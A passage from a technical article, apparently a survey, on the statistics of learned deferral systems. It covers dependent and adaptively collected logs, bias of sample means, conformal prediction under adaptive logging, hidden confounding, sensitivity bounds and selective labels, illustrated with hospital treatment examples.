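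Compliance therefore covers doctors who learn from experience, but not a patient who returns ten times with a weak heart that the file never mentions, because the results of earlier visits then help predict the results of later ones.

The methods from earlier sections rely on different assumptions:

| Method | What its guarantee or probability takes for granted |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for one finished policy | Whole trajectories are independent |
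| Certified thresholds | Held-out cases or episodes are independent and resemble future ones |
| Policy Learning with Abstention | Single-decision records are independent |
| SPIBB | The records of each state-action pair are independent draws |
| Decision Points RL | Trajectories are independent and come from one logging policy |
| Sequential learning-to-defer, expert-supervised RL | Outcomes follow the modelled process, and the prior is reasonable |
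| Pessimistic value iteration | The log is compliant |

The two Bayesian methods in the table also tolerate adaptive logging, in the sense that the same records give the same posterior whether or not doctors chose treatments based on earlier results. Such choices add no information about recovery rates beyond those results. But Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) warn in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* that purely Bayesian estimates can behave poorly over repeated experiments.

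### Ten records from each patient

Suppose the hospital's 200 records of treatment B come from 20 patients with ten records each. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any independent quantities between 0 and 1, so the hospital can average each patient's ten outcomes and treat the 20 averages as its data. The overall average is still 85%, but the allowance for chance grows from 0.087 to 0.274, and the lower bound falls from 0.763 to 0.576. That is below A's upper bound of 0.761, so a system that would have given B to new patients should now defer. If A's 400 records came from only 40 patients, A's upper bound would also rise, to 0.894.

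How much the repeat visits are really worth depends on how similar a patient's outcomes are. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two outcomes of the same patient, the 200 records are as informative about the average as

$$\frac{200}{1+9\rho}$$

independent ones. This is 200 if $\rho$ is 0, 105 if it is 0.1 and 20 if it is 1, so even a weak correlation nearly halves the evidence.

Hoeffding's inequality does not depend on $\rho$. The empirical Bernstein bound does indirectly, because patients' averages vary less when the visits are nearly independent. With 200 patients and ten records each, the empirical Bernstein allowance would be about 0.065 if the visits were independent and 0.112 if each patient always had the same outcome. Hoeffding's would be 0.087 in both cases. With 20 patients, the range term of the empirical Bernstein bound alone is 0.45.

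When no state recurs exactly, Decision Points RL counts nearby records to decide whether an action has enough support. Sharma and colleagues' analysis assumes that each patient's trajectory contributes only its first such record, but their experiments include all of them because this reduces the variance of the estimates. The intensive-care data has about 58 recorded steps per patient, so a single patient who stayed in a similar state and kept getting the same treatment could supply all 50 records that the system required. With one record per patient and the same minimum, fewer actions would have had enough support.

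### Collecting more data after good results

Toss a fair coin, and toss it again only if it lands heads. Half the time the first toss is tails and the average number of heads per toss is 0. A quarter of the time the tosses are heads and tails, with an average of 0.5, and a quarter of the time they are both heads, with an average of 1. The expected average is

$$\tfrac12\times 0+\tfrac14\times\tfrac12+\tfrac14\times 1=0.375 ,$$

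although every toss is fair and the log is compliant. A bad first result stands uncorrected, while a good one leads to a second toss that will probably pull the average down.

In *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019), a general formula gives the bias of the average $\hat\mu$ over a random number $N$ of records:

$$\mathbb E[\hat\mu]-\mu=-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu,N)}{\mathbb E[N]} .$$

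For the coin, the covariance is 0.1875 and the expected number of tosses is 1.5, so the bias is −0.1875/1.5 = −0.125. The formula holds because the expected number of heads is half the expected number of tosses. If many hospitals followed the coin's rule, pooling their records would give the right rate, but averaging their separate averages would still give 0.375.

In *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) prove that the average recorded result for every treatment is biased downward if two conditions hold. First, if doctors would choose a treatment after poor results, they would also choose it after better ones, all else being equal. Second, when doctors pass over a treatment, its past results don't influence which other treatment they choose. Many standard algorithms for learning by trial and error meet both conditions.

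In the paper's smallest example, one patient gets treatment A, one gets B, and a third gets whichever worked better, or A if there is a tie. The biases are

$$-\tfrac12\,\mu_A(1-\mu_A)\,\mu_B\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\tfrac12\,\mu_B(1-\mu_B)(1-\mu_A) .$$

The coin example is the special case in which A works half the time and B always works. If the true recovery rates are 70% for A and 85% for B, the expected average is too low by 8.9 points for A and 1.9 points for B.

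The effect on deferral depends on which estimate is further off. If the system compares B with a known standard, an average that is too low makes it defer more often than it should. If it compares B with A and both estimates come from the adaptive log, A's larger bias raises B's expected lead from 15 points to 22 in this example, which would make the system too ready to act.

### When the bias turns positive

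Shin and colleagues show that stopping and choosing have the opposite effect. If a hospital stops collecting data once a treatment looks good, the treatment's expected average is too high. The same is true if someone picks the treatment with the best results. In the extreme case where a hospital uses a treatment until its first success, the expected average is $\mu\ln(1/\mu)/(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the true success rate. This is 69% for a treatment that works half the time.

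Averaging within each patient first, as in the calculation with 20 patients, can bias the estimate when the number of visits depends on their outcomes. Suppose patients come back until they recover, and each visit succeeds with probability 50% regardless of earlier visits. The expected result is then 69%, so the lower bound applies to 69% rather than the true success rate of 50%. Using only each patient's first visit avoids this bias.

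The paper also gives the example of a test that alternates between two treatments and stops when one particular treatment is clearly ahead. That treatment's average is biased upward, and the other's is biased downward. If a hospital ran such a trial of B against A, stopping when B was clearly ahead, and fed the results into a deferral system, the system would overestimate B and underestimate A. Both errors would push it towards acting.

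When sampling, stopping and choosing all depend on the results, the overall bias can be upward or downward. Shin and colleagues prove that lil'UCB, an algorithm that searches for the best of several options, always gives an upward-biased average for the option it reports.

### How large the bias is

*Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) derives the size of the bias for a family of algorithms that includes UCB1. At each step $t$, UCB1 chooses the option with the highest value of its average reward plus $\sqrt{2\ln t/n}$, where $n$ is the number of times it has tried that option. Measured in standard errors, the bias in an option's average shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\ln T}$, where $T$ is the total number of trials, unless that option is better than all the others.

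The bias shrinks slowly, but it is small to begin with. After a million patients, UCB1 would have given a treatment that is 15 points worse than the best one to about 1,200 patients. If that treatment's recovery rate is 70%, the leading term of the formula gives a bias of −0.2 points, compared with a standard error of 1.3 points. A single best treatment has practically no bias, but if two treatments were equally good, each would have half a million records and a bias of about 9% of the standard error.

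The downward bias makes upper confidence bounds fail more often than they should and lower bounds less often. Suppose two treatments are equally good and their outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The formula implies that after 10,000 patients, a standard upper bound designed to fail 5% of the time fails about 5.6% of the time, and a lower bound about 4.4%. After a million patients, the upper bound still fails about 5.5% of the time. A lower bound on B is therefore slightly safer than its stated failure rate suggests, and an upper bound on A is slightly too low.

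These formulas cover only algorithms that settle into a predictable division of trials between the options. They don't cover doctors or Thompson sampling, a popular method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best. A hospital with 20 records of B is also closer to the situation of the coin tosser, whose estimate was 12.5 points too low, than to that of an algorithm with a million patients.

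### Reading outcomes off a tape

Finite-sample bounds can still hold under adaptive logging, though they are somewhat looser. Madhow, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, show this with a thought experiment. For every step, state and action, imagine a tape of outcomes drawn independently before the first patient arrived. Whenever doctors take that action in that state at that step, they read the next entry on its tape. The resulting log has the same distribution as the real one. The doctors' choices affect how many entries they read from each tape, but not what those entries are.

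Suppose the log has $n$ records, of which $N_B$ are of treatment B. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to the average of B, because $N_B$ depends on the outcomes. It does apply to the first $j$ entries of B's tape for any fixed $j$. If each of the $n$ possible lengths gets a failure probability of $\delta/n$, the union bound covers whichever length occurs:

$$\mu\;\ge\;\bar R-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{2N_B}}\qquad\text{with probability at least }1-\delta .$$

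The extra factor $n$ inside the logarithm makes the allowance larger. With 400 records of A and 200 of B, B's allowance rises from 0.087 to 0.153 and its lower bound falls to 0.697, so the system defers. The hospital would need about three times as many records of B to get the old allowance back. With a log of a million records, it would need 5.6 times as many. A hospital that already corrects for 1,000 simultaneous bounds would need only about 1.6 times as many with the log of 600.

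Madhow and colleagues also mention removing the adaptivity by discarding data. An analyst finds the smallest count $N$ of any state-action pair and keeps only the first $N$ records of every pair, which the paper describes as independent given $N$. This fails when $N$ depends on the outcomes. In the coin example, the first toss is heads in every log with two tosses, so the tosses are no longer fair given their number. Fixing the number in advance avoids the problem. The first 20 entries on a tape are independent whatever the doctors do, so the analyst can use them safely as long as the doctors are almost certain to read that far.

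The tape argument also assumes that each entry is an independent draw. That assumption fails if doctors save B for patients they can see will recover, or if ten entries in a row belong to the same patient.

### Enough records in this log, not just on average

A natural assumption about a fixed logging policy is that it tries every action often enough. An adaptive policy can do so on average and still produce useless logs. Madhow and colleagues construct a problem in which each patient first moves to one of two states with equal probability, and the doctor then goes left or right. If the first patient lands in one of these states, the doctors always go left. If the first patient lands in the other, they alternate between left and right from one patient to the next.

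Averaged over both possibilities, about a quarter of all patients go right. But half of the logs contain no patient who went right, so those logs can't show whether going right earns 0 or 1. For any method of estimating the value of always going right, there is a version of the problem in which the estimate is off by more than one half with probability greater than one quarter, however long the log is.

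A companion paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019), has a simpler example with outcomes that follow a bell curve. The experimenter tries an option once, abandons it for good if the result is among the most extreme 5%, and otherwise keeps choosing it forever. The expected number of records for that option grows without limit, but in one log in 20 the estimate is always based on a single result, about two standard deviations or more from the true average.

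A deferral system can count the records in its log instead of relying on expected counts. The upper bounds in Madhow and colleagues' paper likewise assume that, with high probability, every state-action pair actually receives a minimum share of the records. In the left-or-right problem, requiring a minimum count would make the system defer on going right exactly when the log contains no information about going right.

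### Estimating later values from the same log

When decisions come in sequences, the system also estimates the values of later states from the same log. The tape argument works for the average of any fixed function of the next state, but an estimated value function isn't fixed, because it depends on the entries that the system is averaging.

One solution is to bound the error in the whole distribution of next states. The bound then holds for every policy and every value function at once, including a value function estimated from the log. But it is wider than a bound for a single fixed value function by a factor of about $\sqrt{|S|}$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. With 25 states it is five times as wide, so the same precision takes 25 times as many records.

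If someone chose the policy without looking at the log, Madhow and colleagues can avoid most of this cost. They write $P$ for the true transition probabilities, $\hat P$ for the estimated ones, $V$ for the policy's true value function and $\hat V$ for its estimate, and split the error into

$$(\hat P-P)\hat V=(\hat P-P)V+(\hat P-P)(\hat V-V) .$$

The true value function doesn't depend on the data, so the tape argument applies to the first term. The other term is a product of two errors and shrinks much faster as records accumulate. Without constants and logarithms, the error in the policy's value is at most

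$$\sum_{h}\sum_{s,a}d_h^\pi(s,a)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(V_{h+1}(s')\mid s,a\big)}{n_h(s,a)}}\;+\;\frac{H^3|S|}{n_{\min}} ,$$

where $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of such records and $n_{\min}$ is the smallest of these numbers.

A state-action pair contributes a lot to the sum if the policy often reaches it, its consequences vary widely in value and the log has few records of it. The extra term can dominate until the log has many records of every pair. With ten steps and 25 states, it is $25{,}000/n_{\min}$, so even the rarest pair needs 25,000 records before the term falls to 1. A deferral system that learned its policy from the log can't use this bound on the same log, and needs either the version for all policies or fresh data.

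A hospital that controls its own data collection can also try each version of its policy on two patients and let only one of the two outcomes influence later versions. The other patients' records are then independent given the policies, but this requires twice as much data. Madhow and colleagues used a similar set-up to measure how much adaptivity matters in a toy problem with two states, two actions and five steps. They compared 10,000 adaptive logs with independent data from the same policies. For a poor policy, the adaptive logs seemed to give slightly lower estimates, but the confidence intervals included zero, and the errors were about the same size.

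### Adaptively weighted intervals

The tape argument works for any compliant log but gives wide bounds. If a program chose the actions at random and recorded the probabilities it used, Hadad and colleagues' method gives narrower confidence intervals.

In their example, two equally good treatments have equal chances in the first half of a trial, and the one that looks better gets 90% of the patients in the second half. The simple average of each treatment's outcomes is too low, for the same reason as with the coin. Dividing each outcome by its propensity removes this bias, but the precision of the estimate then depends on early luck. A treatment that looked good early on has many records in the second half and a precise estimate, while one that looked bad has few records, each counted ten times, and a less precise estimate. As a result, the errors don't follow the bell curve that ordinary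 intervals assume.

The solution is to compute a doubly robust estimate for each patient $t$, using the treatment's propensity $e_t$ at that point and predictions based only on earlier patients. Each score, $\hat\Gamma_t$, is right on average, whatever happened before. The final estimate is the weighted average $\sum_t h_t\hat\Gamma_t/\sum_t h_t$. In the simplest version, the weight $h_t$ is proportional to $\sqrt{e_t}$. The variance of a score is roughly proportional to $1/e_t$, so with these weights every patient contributes about the same variance to the weighted sum. In the second half of the example, a record of the unlucky treatment counts about three times instead of ten.

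The method needs known propensities, which may shrink over time, but more slowly than $1/t$. Its intervals reach their stated coverage only as the trial gets long, and they are valid only at a trial length fixed in advance. Hadad and colleagues tested them in simulated trials with three treatments. Coverage was roughly right even when the worst treatment got only about 50 of 100,000 patients. Ordinary intervals around the simple average contained the true value far too rarely when the treatments were equally or almost equally good.

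They also tried confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size at once. These remain valid if someone stops the trial because of its results, and they need only a limit on the range or variance of the outcomes, not propensities, but they were often wide. A hospital would probably have to accept the wide intervals because its doctors can't state their propensities. The owners of tutoring software that randomises its questions could use the weighted intervals instead.

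### What whole trajectories add

Ten records from one patient should count as less evidence than ten from different patients, but together they can contain information that unlinked records lack. Suppose equal numbers of patients get treatment A and treatment B at their first visit, and doctors then record all of them as "stable". By the second visit, 20% of the patients who got A and 80% of those who got B have recovered, so half of all stable patients recover. An analyst who can follow each patient will see that B is better. If the transitions are separated, the analyst will see only that both treatments lead to "stable" and that half of stable patients recover, and will conclude that A and B are equally good.

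In this example, the recorded state leaves something out. Learning algorithms can have a similar problem even with complete records, when there are too many states to treat separately and the features they use don't distinguish some of them. In 2022, Foster and colleagues proved that when the log consists of separate transitions, the number needed can grow with the number of states, even if the log supports every policy well and a known class of functions contains every policy's value function.

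Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2025), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, show that whole trajectories remove this obstacle in one important case. The value function of every policy must be linear in $d$ known features, and the analyst must know the logging policy. Apart from constants and logarithms, the number of independent trajectories that suffices to estimate a policy's value to within $\varepsilon$ is then

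$$\frac{C^5H^7d^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $C$ limits how much more often any policy could reach a state-action pair than the logging policy does. The number of states doesn't appear. The result is still a statement about growth rates and not a usable sample size. With $C=2$, ten steps, five features and an error of 1 on a total reward of at most 10, the formula gives 40 billion trajectories.

Having whole trajectories doesn't always help. The 2024 paper *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (not the 2020 tutorial with the same main title) assumes only that the known class contains the value function of the policy being evaluated. Under that assumption, the number of trajectories needed can grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the log supports that policy well. Following individual patients worked in the example because there was only one treatment decision. With ten decisions in a row,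 hardly any patients would have received exactly the treatments a new policy prescribes.

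## When outcomes are seen only for the actions taken

A log of ten million independent patients can still give the wrong recovery rate for treatment B, because it shows B's results only for the patients whose doctors chose B. If the other patients would have recovered at a different rate with B, the average of B's records converges to the wrong number as records are added. If the log contains the information behind the doctors' choices, the analyst can correct for this by reweighting the records. Otherwise, no calculation on the log alone can recover the true rate.

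### Intervals that are right only for the patients in the log

Suppose a hospital wants 90% prediction intervals for the length of stay under treatment B. Half of its patients are mild cases and half are severe, as recorded in their files. A program assigns B to 95% of the mild cases and 5% of the severe ones, so 95% of the records for B come from mild cases. Intervals calibrated on those records could contain the true stay for 94% of mild cases and only 14% of severe ones, which averages 90% over the records. If every patient received B, the same intervals would contain only 54% of the stays.

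Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, give names to these two averages. Let $a_t$ be the action taken for patient $t$, $C_t(a)$ the prediction set for action $a$, and $Y_t(a)$ the outcome that the patient would have under $a$. Coverage on the logged stream and the counterfactual coverage of action $a$ are

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb 1\{Y_t(a_t)\in C_t(a_t)\}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb 1\{Y_t(a)\in C_t(a)\}.$$

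The hospital can compute the first, but a system comparing B with A for a new patient needs the second, which includes outcomes that never happened.

Logged coverage is easy to keep on target. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, widens its prediction sets after an outcome falls outside one and narrows them slightly after an outcome falls inside. With the step size in Qiao and colleagues' experiments, its logged coverage over 20,000 patients stays within one percentage point of the target, whatever the outcomes and however the program chooses actions.

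Qiao and colleagues prove that this does not guarantee accurate counterfactual coverage. They define $\rho$ as the largest difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the choice of action can make to the distribution of outcomes in the same recorded situation. For any small positive $\rho$, they construct a problem with two situations and two actions. In this problem, if a method's sets settle at the right width for each action's logged outcomes, its counterfactual coverage for at least one action is off by a fixed multiple of $\rho$ on average, however long the log. Adaptive logging does not cause this error, because the logging policy never changes and tries both actions in both situations.

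The error can be large. In one simulation, the logging policy could choose an action with a probability as low as one in a thousand. Adaptive conformal inference aimed for 90% coverage, but its sets contained only about 42% of the outcomes of the worst-affected action. Coverage measured on the logged data would still have been close to 90%.

Rarity alone does not cause this. In another simulation, the situation determined when the logging policy favoured three of five actions, while the other two came up only through random exploration:

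| Action | Share of decisions | Chosen by | Coverage error, adaptive conformal inference | Coverage error, propensity-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Situation | 18.6 points | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 20% | Situation | 22.2 points | 1.6 points |
| 3 | 20% | Situation | 22.3 points | 1.8 points |
| 4 | 5% | Chance | 0.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 5 | 5% | Chance | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |

The most common action had a large error and the two rarest had almost none.

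### Weighting each miss by its propensity

The last column comes from Qiao and colleagues' correction, propensity-weighted online conformal prediction. It works as follows:

1. Keep a separate list of past prediction errors for each action, and a working error level $\alpha_t(a)$ that starts at the target $\alpha$, say 10%.
2. For each new patient, give every action an interval whose half-width is the $1-\alpha_t(a)$ quantile of that action's past errors.
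3. Once the outcome is known, compute for every action
$$Z_t(a)=\frac{\mathbb 1\{a_t=a\}}{\pi_t(a\mid X_t)}\,\mathbb 1\{Y_t\notin C_t(a)\},$$
where $\pi_t(a\mid X_t)$ is the action's propensity at that moment.
4. Set $\alpha_{t+1}(a)=\alpha_t(a)+\gamma\,(\alpha-Z_t(a))$, where $\gamma$ is a small step size.

Among hospital patients who received B, a miss counts as $1/0.95$, or 1.05, for a mild patient and 20 for a severe one. With the intervals described above, the average of $Z$ is 0.46, which equals the share of stays that the intervals would miss if everyone received B. The working error level falls, and the intervals widen until the average is 0.10.

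The proof assumes only that the program draws each action at random with the recorded probability. Patients need not be independent, so the correction works even under adaptive logging, which invalidates ordinary conformal guarantees.

Correct intervals look too wide when checked only against logged outcomes. In the simulation with five actions, the corrected intervals contained 97% of the logged outcomes, as did ideal intervals computed from all the counterfactual outcomes. Adaptive conformal inference met the 90% target exactly, but its intervals were about 28% too narrow. A hospital that monitored only coverage of logged outcomes would wrongly choose adaptive conformal inference.

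With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error in counterfactual coverage over $K$ actions is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{T\pi_{\min}}}+\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{T\pi_{\min}},$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is the smallest propensity that any action can have. The product $T\pi_{\min}$ is the number of records that even the rarest action can expect. With 20,000 patients, it is 1,000 if the smallest propensity is 5% and only 20 if it is 0.1%. Qiao and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, unless it often gives uninformative sets.

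The correction is only as good as the propensities. If the hospital believes that a propensity is 5% when it is really 4%, its estimate of the miss rate is a fifth too low. The doubly robust version adds a model $\hat\mu$ of the miss rate, as doubly robust value estimates do for outcomes:

$$Z_t^{\mathrm{DR}}(a)=\hat\mu_t(a,X_t)+\frac{\mathbb 1\{a_t=a\}}{\hat\pi_t(a\mid X_t)}\Big(\mathbb 1\{Y_t\notin C_t(a)\}-\hat\mu_t(a,X_t)\Big).$$

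Its bias is the error in $\hat\mu$ times the error in $\hat\pi$, divided by $\hat\pi$. If the model's miss rate is off by two points, the same error in the propensity now causes a bias of only 0.4 points.

In a simulation with two actions, adaptive conformal inference had a counterfactual error of 25 points, while the weighted and doubly robust versions each had an error of less than 2. When Qiao and colleagues supplied uniform propensities instead of the true ones, the weighted version's error rose to 25 points, but the doubly robust version's rose to only 3. The corrections had little room to help on data from a fashion retailer and from the stock market, where the uncorrected method was off by only about 2.5 points.

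The guarantee excludes logging policies whose propensities can fall to zero. These include UCB algorithms, which choose one option with certainty, and Thompson sampling, which can make an option's probability fall to zero unless it is forced to keep exploring. They also include doctors who never give a drug to patients with kidney disease. The guarantee also excludes any logging policy that uses information missing from the record. The method covers only single decisions, not sequences.

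### Earlier methods for a fixed log

Older conformal methods address the related problem of predicting, from a fixed log, how a given patient would fare under a new policy. They also use weights, but differ in what the analyst has to know.

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) weights each calibration error by how much more likely that outcome is under the new policy than under the old one. Estimating these weights requires a model of the outcomes. The intervals' coverage can fall short of its target by up to half the average error in the weights, so if the weights are off by 0.2 on average, a 90% guarantee drops to 80%.

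*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) avoids the outcome model by selecting a subset of the records. For each record, the method draws an artificial action with probability proportional to the new policy's probability divided by the propensity, and keeps the record if the artificial action matches the logged one. Suppose doctors gave A to 95% of patients and B to 5%, and the new policy would give each with probability 50%. The artificial action is then B with probability 95%, so the method keeps about 5% of the A records and 95% of the B records, which leaves about equal numbers of each. An additional weight corrects for situations that the selection over-represents. If the propensities are known, the guarantee holds for any number of records.

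Zhang and colleagues tested the method on an experiment with two million daily users of a video app, some of whom saw a pop-up recommending the search function. Their 90% intervals contained between 89.6% and 91.0% of the outcomes. But the selection keeps only 9.5% of the records in the coin-toss example, and it would keep fewer than one in a thousand with three such decisions in a row.

*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) uses all the trajectories that could produce a given total reward to compute that reward's weight. It also finds that the usual symmetric intervals stay centred on the old policy's results, so they have to be very wide to reach the new policy's. Treating errors above and below the prediction separately lets the interval shift, which makes it shorter.

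All three methods assume that the records (whole trajectories in the last case) are independent and that the file contains everything that influenced both the action and the outcome.

### When doctors know more than the file

Now suppose the file doesn't record severity. Doctors can see it, and they give B to all the mild cases and A to all the severe ones. Under B, 85% of mild cases recover, but only 45% of severe cases would. Under A, 70% of either group would recover. With equal numbers of mild and severe cases, B's true recovery rate across all patients is 65%, and the doctors' overall rate is 77.5%.

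The log contains 10,000 independent records of B with a recovery rate of 85%. Hoeffding's lower bound is about 0.84, well above the doctors' rate, so the system acts. If it gives B to everyone, 12.5 fewer of every 100 patients recover than before. With only 20 records, the system would have correctly deferred. With 38 or more, the bound exceeds B's true recovery rate across all patients. The 95% guarantee still holds, but only for the kind of patient to whom doctors give B.

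This is confounding. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes how selecting the records with a given action also changes the distribution of the hidden cause. Propensity weights cannot correct for this here, because an analyst with only the file would estimate that every patient had a 50% chance of receiving B, when the real chance was 100% for some and zero for the rest.

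The estimate for deferral doesn't have this problem if the same doctors will take over, because the log contains their results. Only the estimate for the system's action is wrong. When doctors give a treatment to the patients it suits best, that error biases the comparison towards acting.

### Delphic uncertainty

No severe patient in this example received B, so the log is consistent with any cure rate for them from 0 to 100%. B could cure 85% of them, if severity doesn't matter, or it could cure 45%. Its overall cure rate could therefore be anything from 42.5% to 92.5%, and more records of the same kind would not narrow this range.

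*Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (Pace, Yèche and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a third kind of uncertainty, in addition to randomness and lack of data. The paper defines a compatible world as a complete account of the hidden causes, the logging policy and the outcomes, which together must reproduce the distribution of the logged data. Delphic uncertainty is the variance of a policy's estimated value across compatible worlds. If B's recovery rate is 85% in one such world and 65% in another, and the two are weighted equally, the standard deviation is ten percentage points, even with unlimited data and no randomness in the outcomes.

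In practice, Pace and colleagues train several neural network models. Each infers a hidden variable from a patient's whole trajectory and uses it to predict both the doctors' choices and the results. The models differ in architecture and in their prior assumptions about the hidden variable. Each model then estimates the value of the policy being considered. During conservative Q-learning, the algorithm subtracts a multiple of the variance between these estimates.

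They first tested this on simulated sepsis patients, with diabetes as the hidden cause. Delphic uncertainty didn't shrink with more data, and it grew with the strength of the confounding. It was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effect depended on diabetes in the simulation. Their learned policies also did better than those of the other methods, especially when confounding was strong.

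The second test used records of more than 33,000 stays in intensive care. Pace and colleagues removed variables from the file to create hidden causes, then used the removed variables to estimate how good each learned policy was. The second column shows how many times likelier a treatment could be for one value of the hidden variable than for another:

| Hidden variable | Strength | Imitating doctors | Conservative Q-learning | With delphic penalty |
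|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | About 200 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |
| Age | 48 | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 29 | 61.8 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| Respiratory diagnosis | 4.4 | 64.0 | 65.9 | 64.7 |
| None | 1 | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |

The penalty helped when confounding was strong. When confounding was weak, it made no clear difference, because most of these figures have a margin of error of about one point. The estimates may also be confounded, because the original records already lacked things that doctors consider, such as parts of the medical history. Six clinicians who compared the policies' choices without knowing their source also supported the method.

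Delphic uncertainty would be a good signal for deferral because it flags cases where a doctor may have relevant information that the patient's file lacks. But it isn't guaranteed to catch all of them. A few trained models cover only a small part of the worlds compatible with the data, and if the models share a wrong assumption, their predictions will agree and still be wrong.

### Sensitivity bounds

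Sensitivity analysis replaces the search through possible worlds with one number that limits how strong the hidden influence can be. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, use the marginal sensitivity model, which compares two odds of receiving a treatment. The first are the odds for all patients with the same file, and the second are the odds for those among them who would have a particular outcome under the treatment. The model assumes that the two differ by at most a factor $\Gamma$. If $\tilde W$ is the inverse of the propensity estimated from the file, the true inverse propensity then lies between

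$$1+\frac{\tilde W-1}{\Gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1+\Gamma(\tilde W-1).$$

Half of the hospital's patients received B, so $\tilde W$ is 2. The worst case gives the smallest weight to every patient who recovered and the largest to every patient who didn't, which puts B's recovery rate at

$$\frac{0.85}{0.85+0.15\,\Gamma}.$$

| Assumed $\Gamma$ | Lowest recovery rate for B |
|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden influence) | 85% |
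| 1.65 | 77.5% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 59% |

The doctors' rate is 77.5%, so the system should defer if $\Gamma$ could be higher than about 1.65. The hospital then has an easier question to answer, which is whether doctors could plausibly be selecting patients that strongly on things they don't write down. (The true $\Gamma$ in this example is 3.7.) *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* likewise recommends trusting the estimate despite the confounding if such a range is narrow, and collecting data that settle the matter if it is wide.

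We cannot determine $\Gamma$ from the log alone, because the same records fit every value in the table. Gao and Yin suggest choosing it using domain knowledge or estimating it from data, but an estimate from data needs a further assumption about how the hidden causes resemble the recorded ones.

Their algorithm learns a treatment rule and a deferral rule together, for the worst weights that $\Gamma$ allows. In a synthetic test, it did best when the assumed $\Gamma$ was close to the true one, and there it also beat the humans alone. A version that allowed for confounding but could not defer almost never beat the humans. In tests based on loan and stroke data, setting $\Gamma$ too high made the results worse, but they were still better than never treating. All the hidden information in these tests was simulated.

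Sequences of decisions are much harder to handle than single decisions. Pace and colleagues describe sensitivity bounds as wide and often poorly suited to sequences. If every treatment has an estimated propensity of one half and $\Gamma$ is 1.65 at each step, the ratio between the weights of two ten-step trajectories could be wrong by a factor of about 150.

### What deferral leaves out of the next log

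Once a deferral system is in use, its decisions affect which outcomes are logged. When it defers, the log records only the result of the doctor's choice, so the hospital can't tell whether the system would have done better. When it acts, the log no longer records how the doctor would have done, so the estimate of the doctor's performance goes out of date.

Statisticians call the general problem "selective labels". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the examples of bail, where courts can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, and loans, where banks never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Testing a predictor on the cases with known outcomes measures its error only for people who were released or given loans.

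Retraining on such data can make the model worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which the only applicants who pass the model's threshold belong to a type that always succeeds. The data for each retraining therefore contain only successes, which push the model's parameter to its limit. The result can be arbitrarily far from the stable solution that full data would give, even though the model has no effect on how people behave.

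A hospital that judged its doctors only by the cases the system hands over would also be judging them on an unusual mix. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) tested several deferral methods on data sets with human annotations and found that all of them handed over a larger share of the rarer class than of the common one. When the system kept few cases, they sometimes handed over the entire rarer class.

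Feedback can also depend on deferral. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model whose answers are checked only if the system defers them to an expert, who is always right. Suppose an error carries a loss of 1 and a review a loss of 0.25, so the system should answer only if it is right at least 75% of the time. At some confidence level its true accuracy is 60%, so it should defer. But if the first answer the expert checks at that level happens to be correct, the observed accuracy is 100%. A system that relies on this figure stops deferring at that level and never gets the feedback that would correct the estimate.

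Saketos and colleagues use a lower confidence bound on accuracy instead. With 100,000 questions planned and any penalty for the queue ignored, the system would need 49 correct answers in a row before it stopped deferring, which would almost never happen at a true accuracy of 60%. The extra loss from learning grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, provided no confidence level is too close to the threshold. In their tests on medical questions, a system that treated the model's confidence as its actual accuracy had 20 to 65 times the extra loss of the best version of their algorithm.

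Caution works here because deferring a question reveals whether the model was right. It doesn't work in the hospital, where deferring to a doctor who prescribes A produces no data on how well B works. A system that rates B low because it has little data on it will keep doing so as long as doctors avoid B.

Feedback may also come late, because the expert's labels arrive only after the question has gone through a queue. In one of Qiao and colleagues' simulations, a delay of 1,000 rounds increased the doubly robust method's coverage error from 6 to 14 points. A method that instead takes a weighted quantile of recent errors stayed at about 4 points.

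### What randomisation and audits would restore

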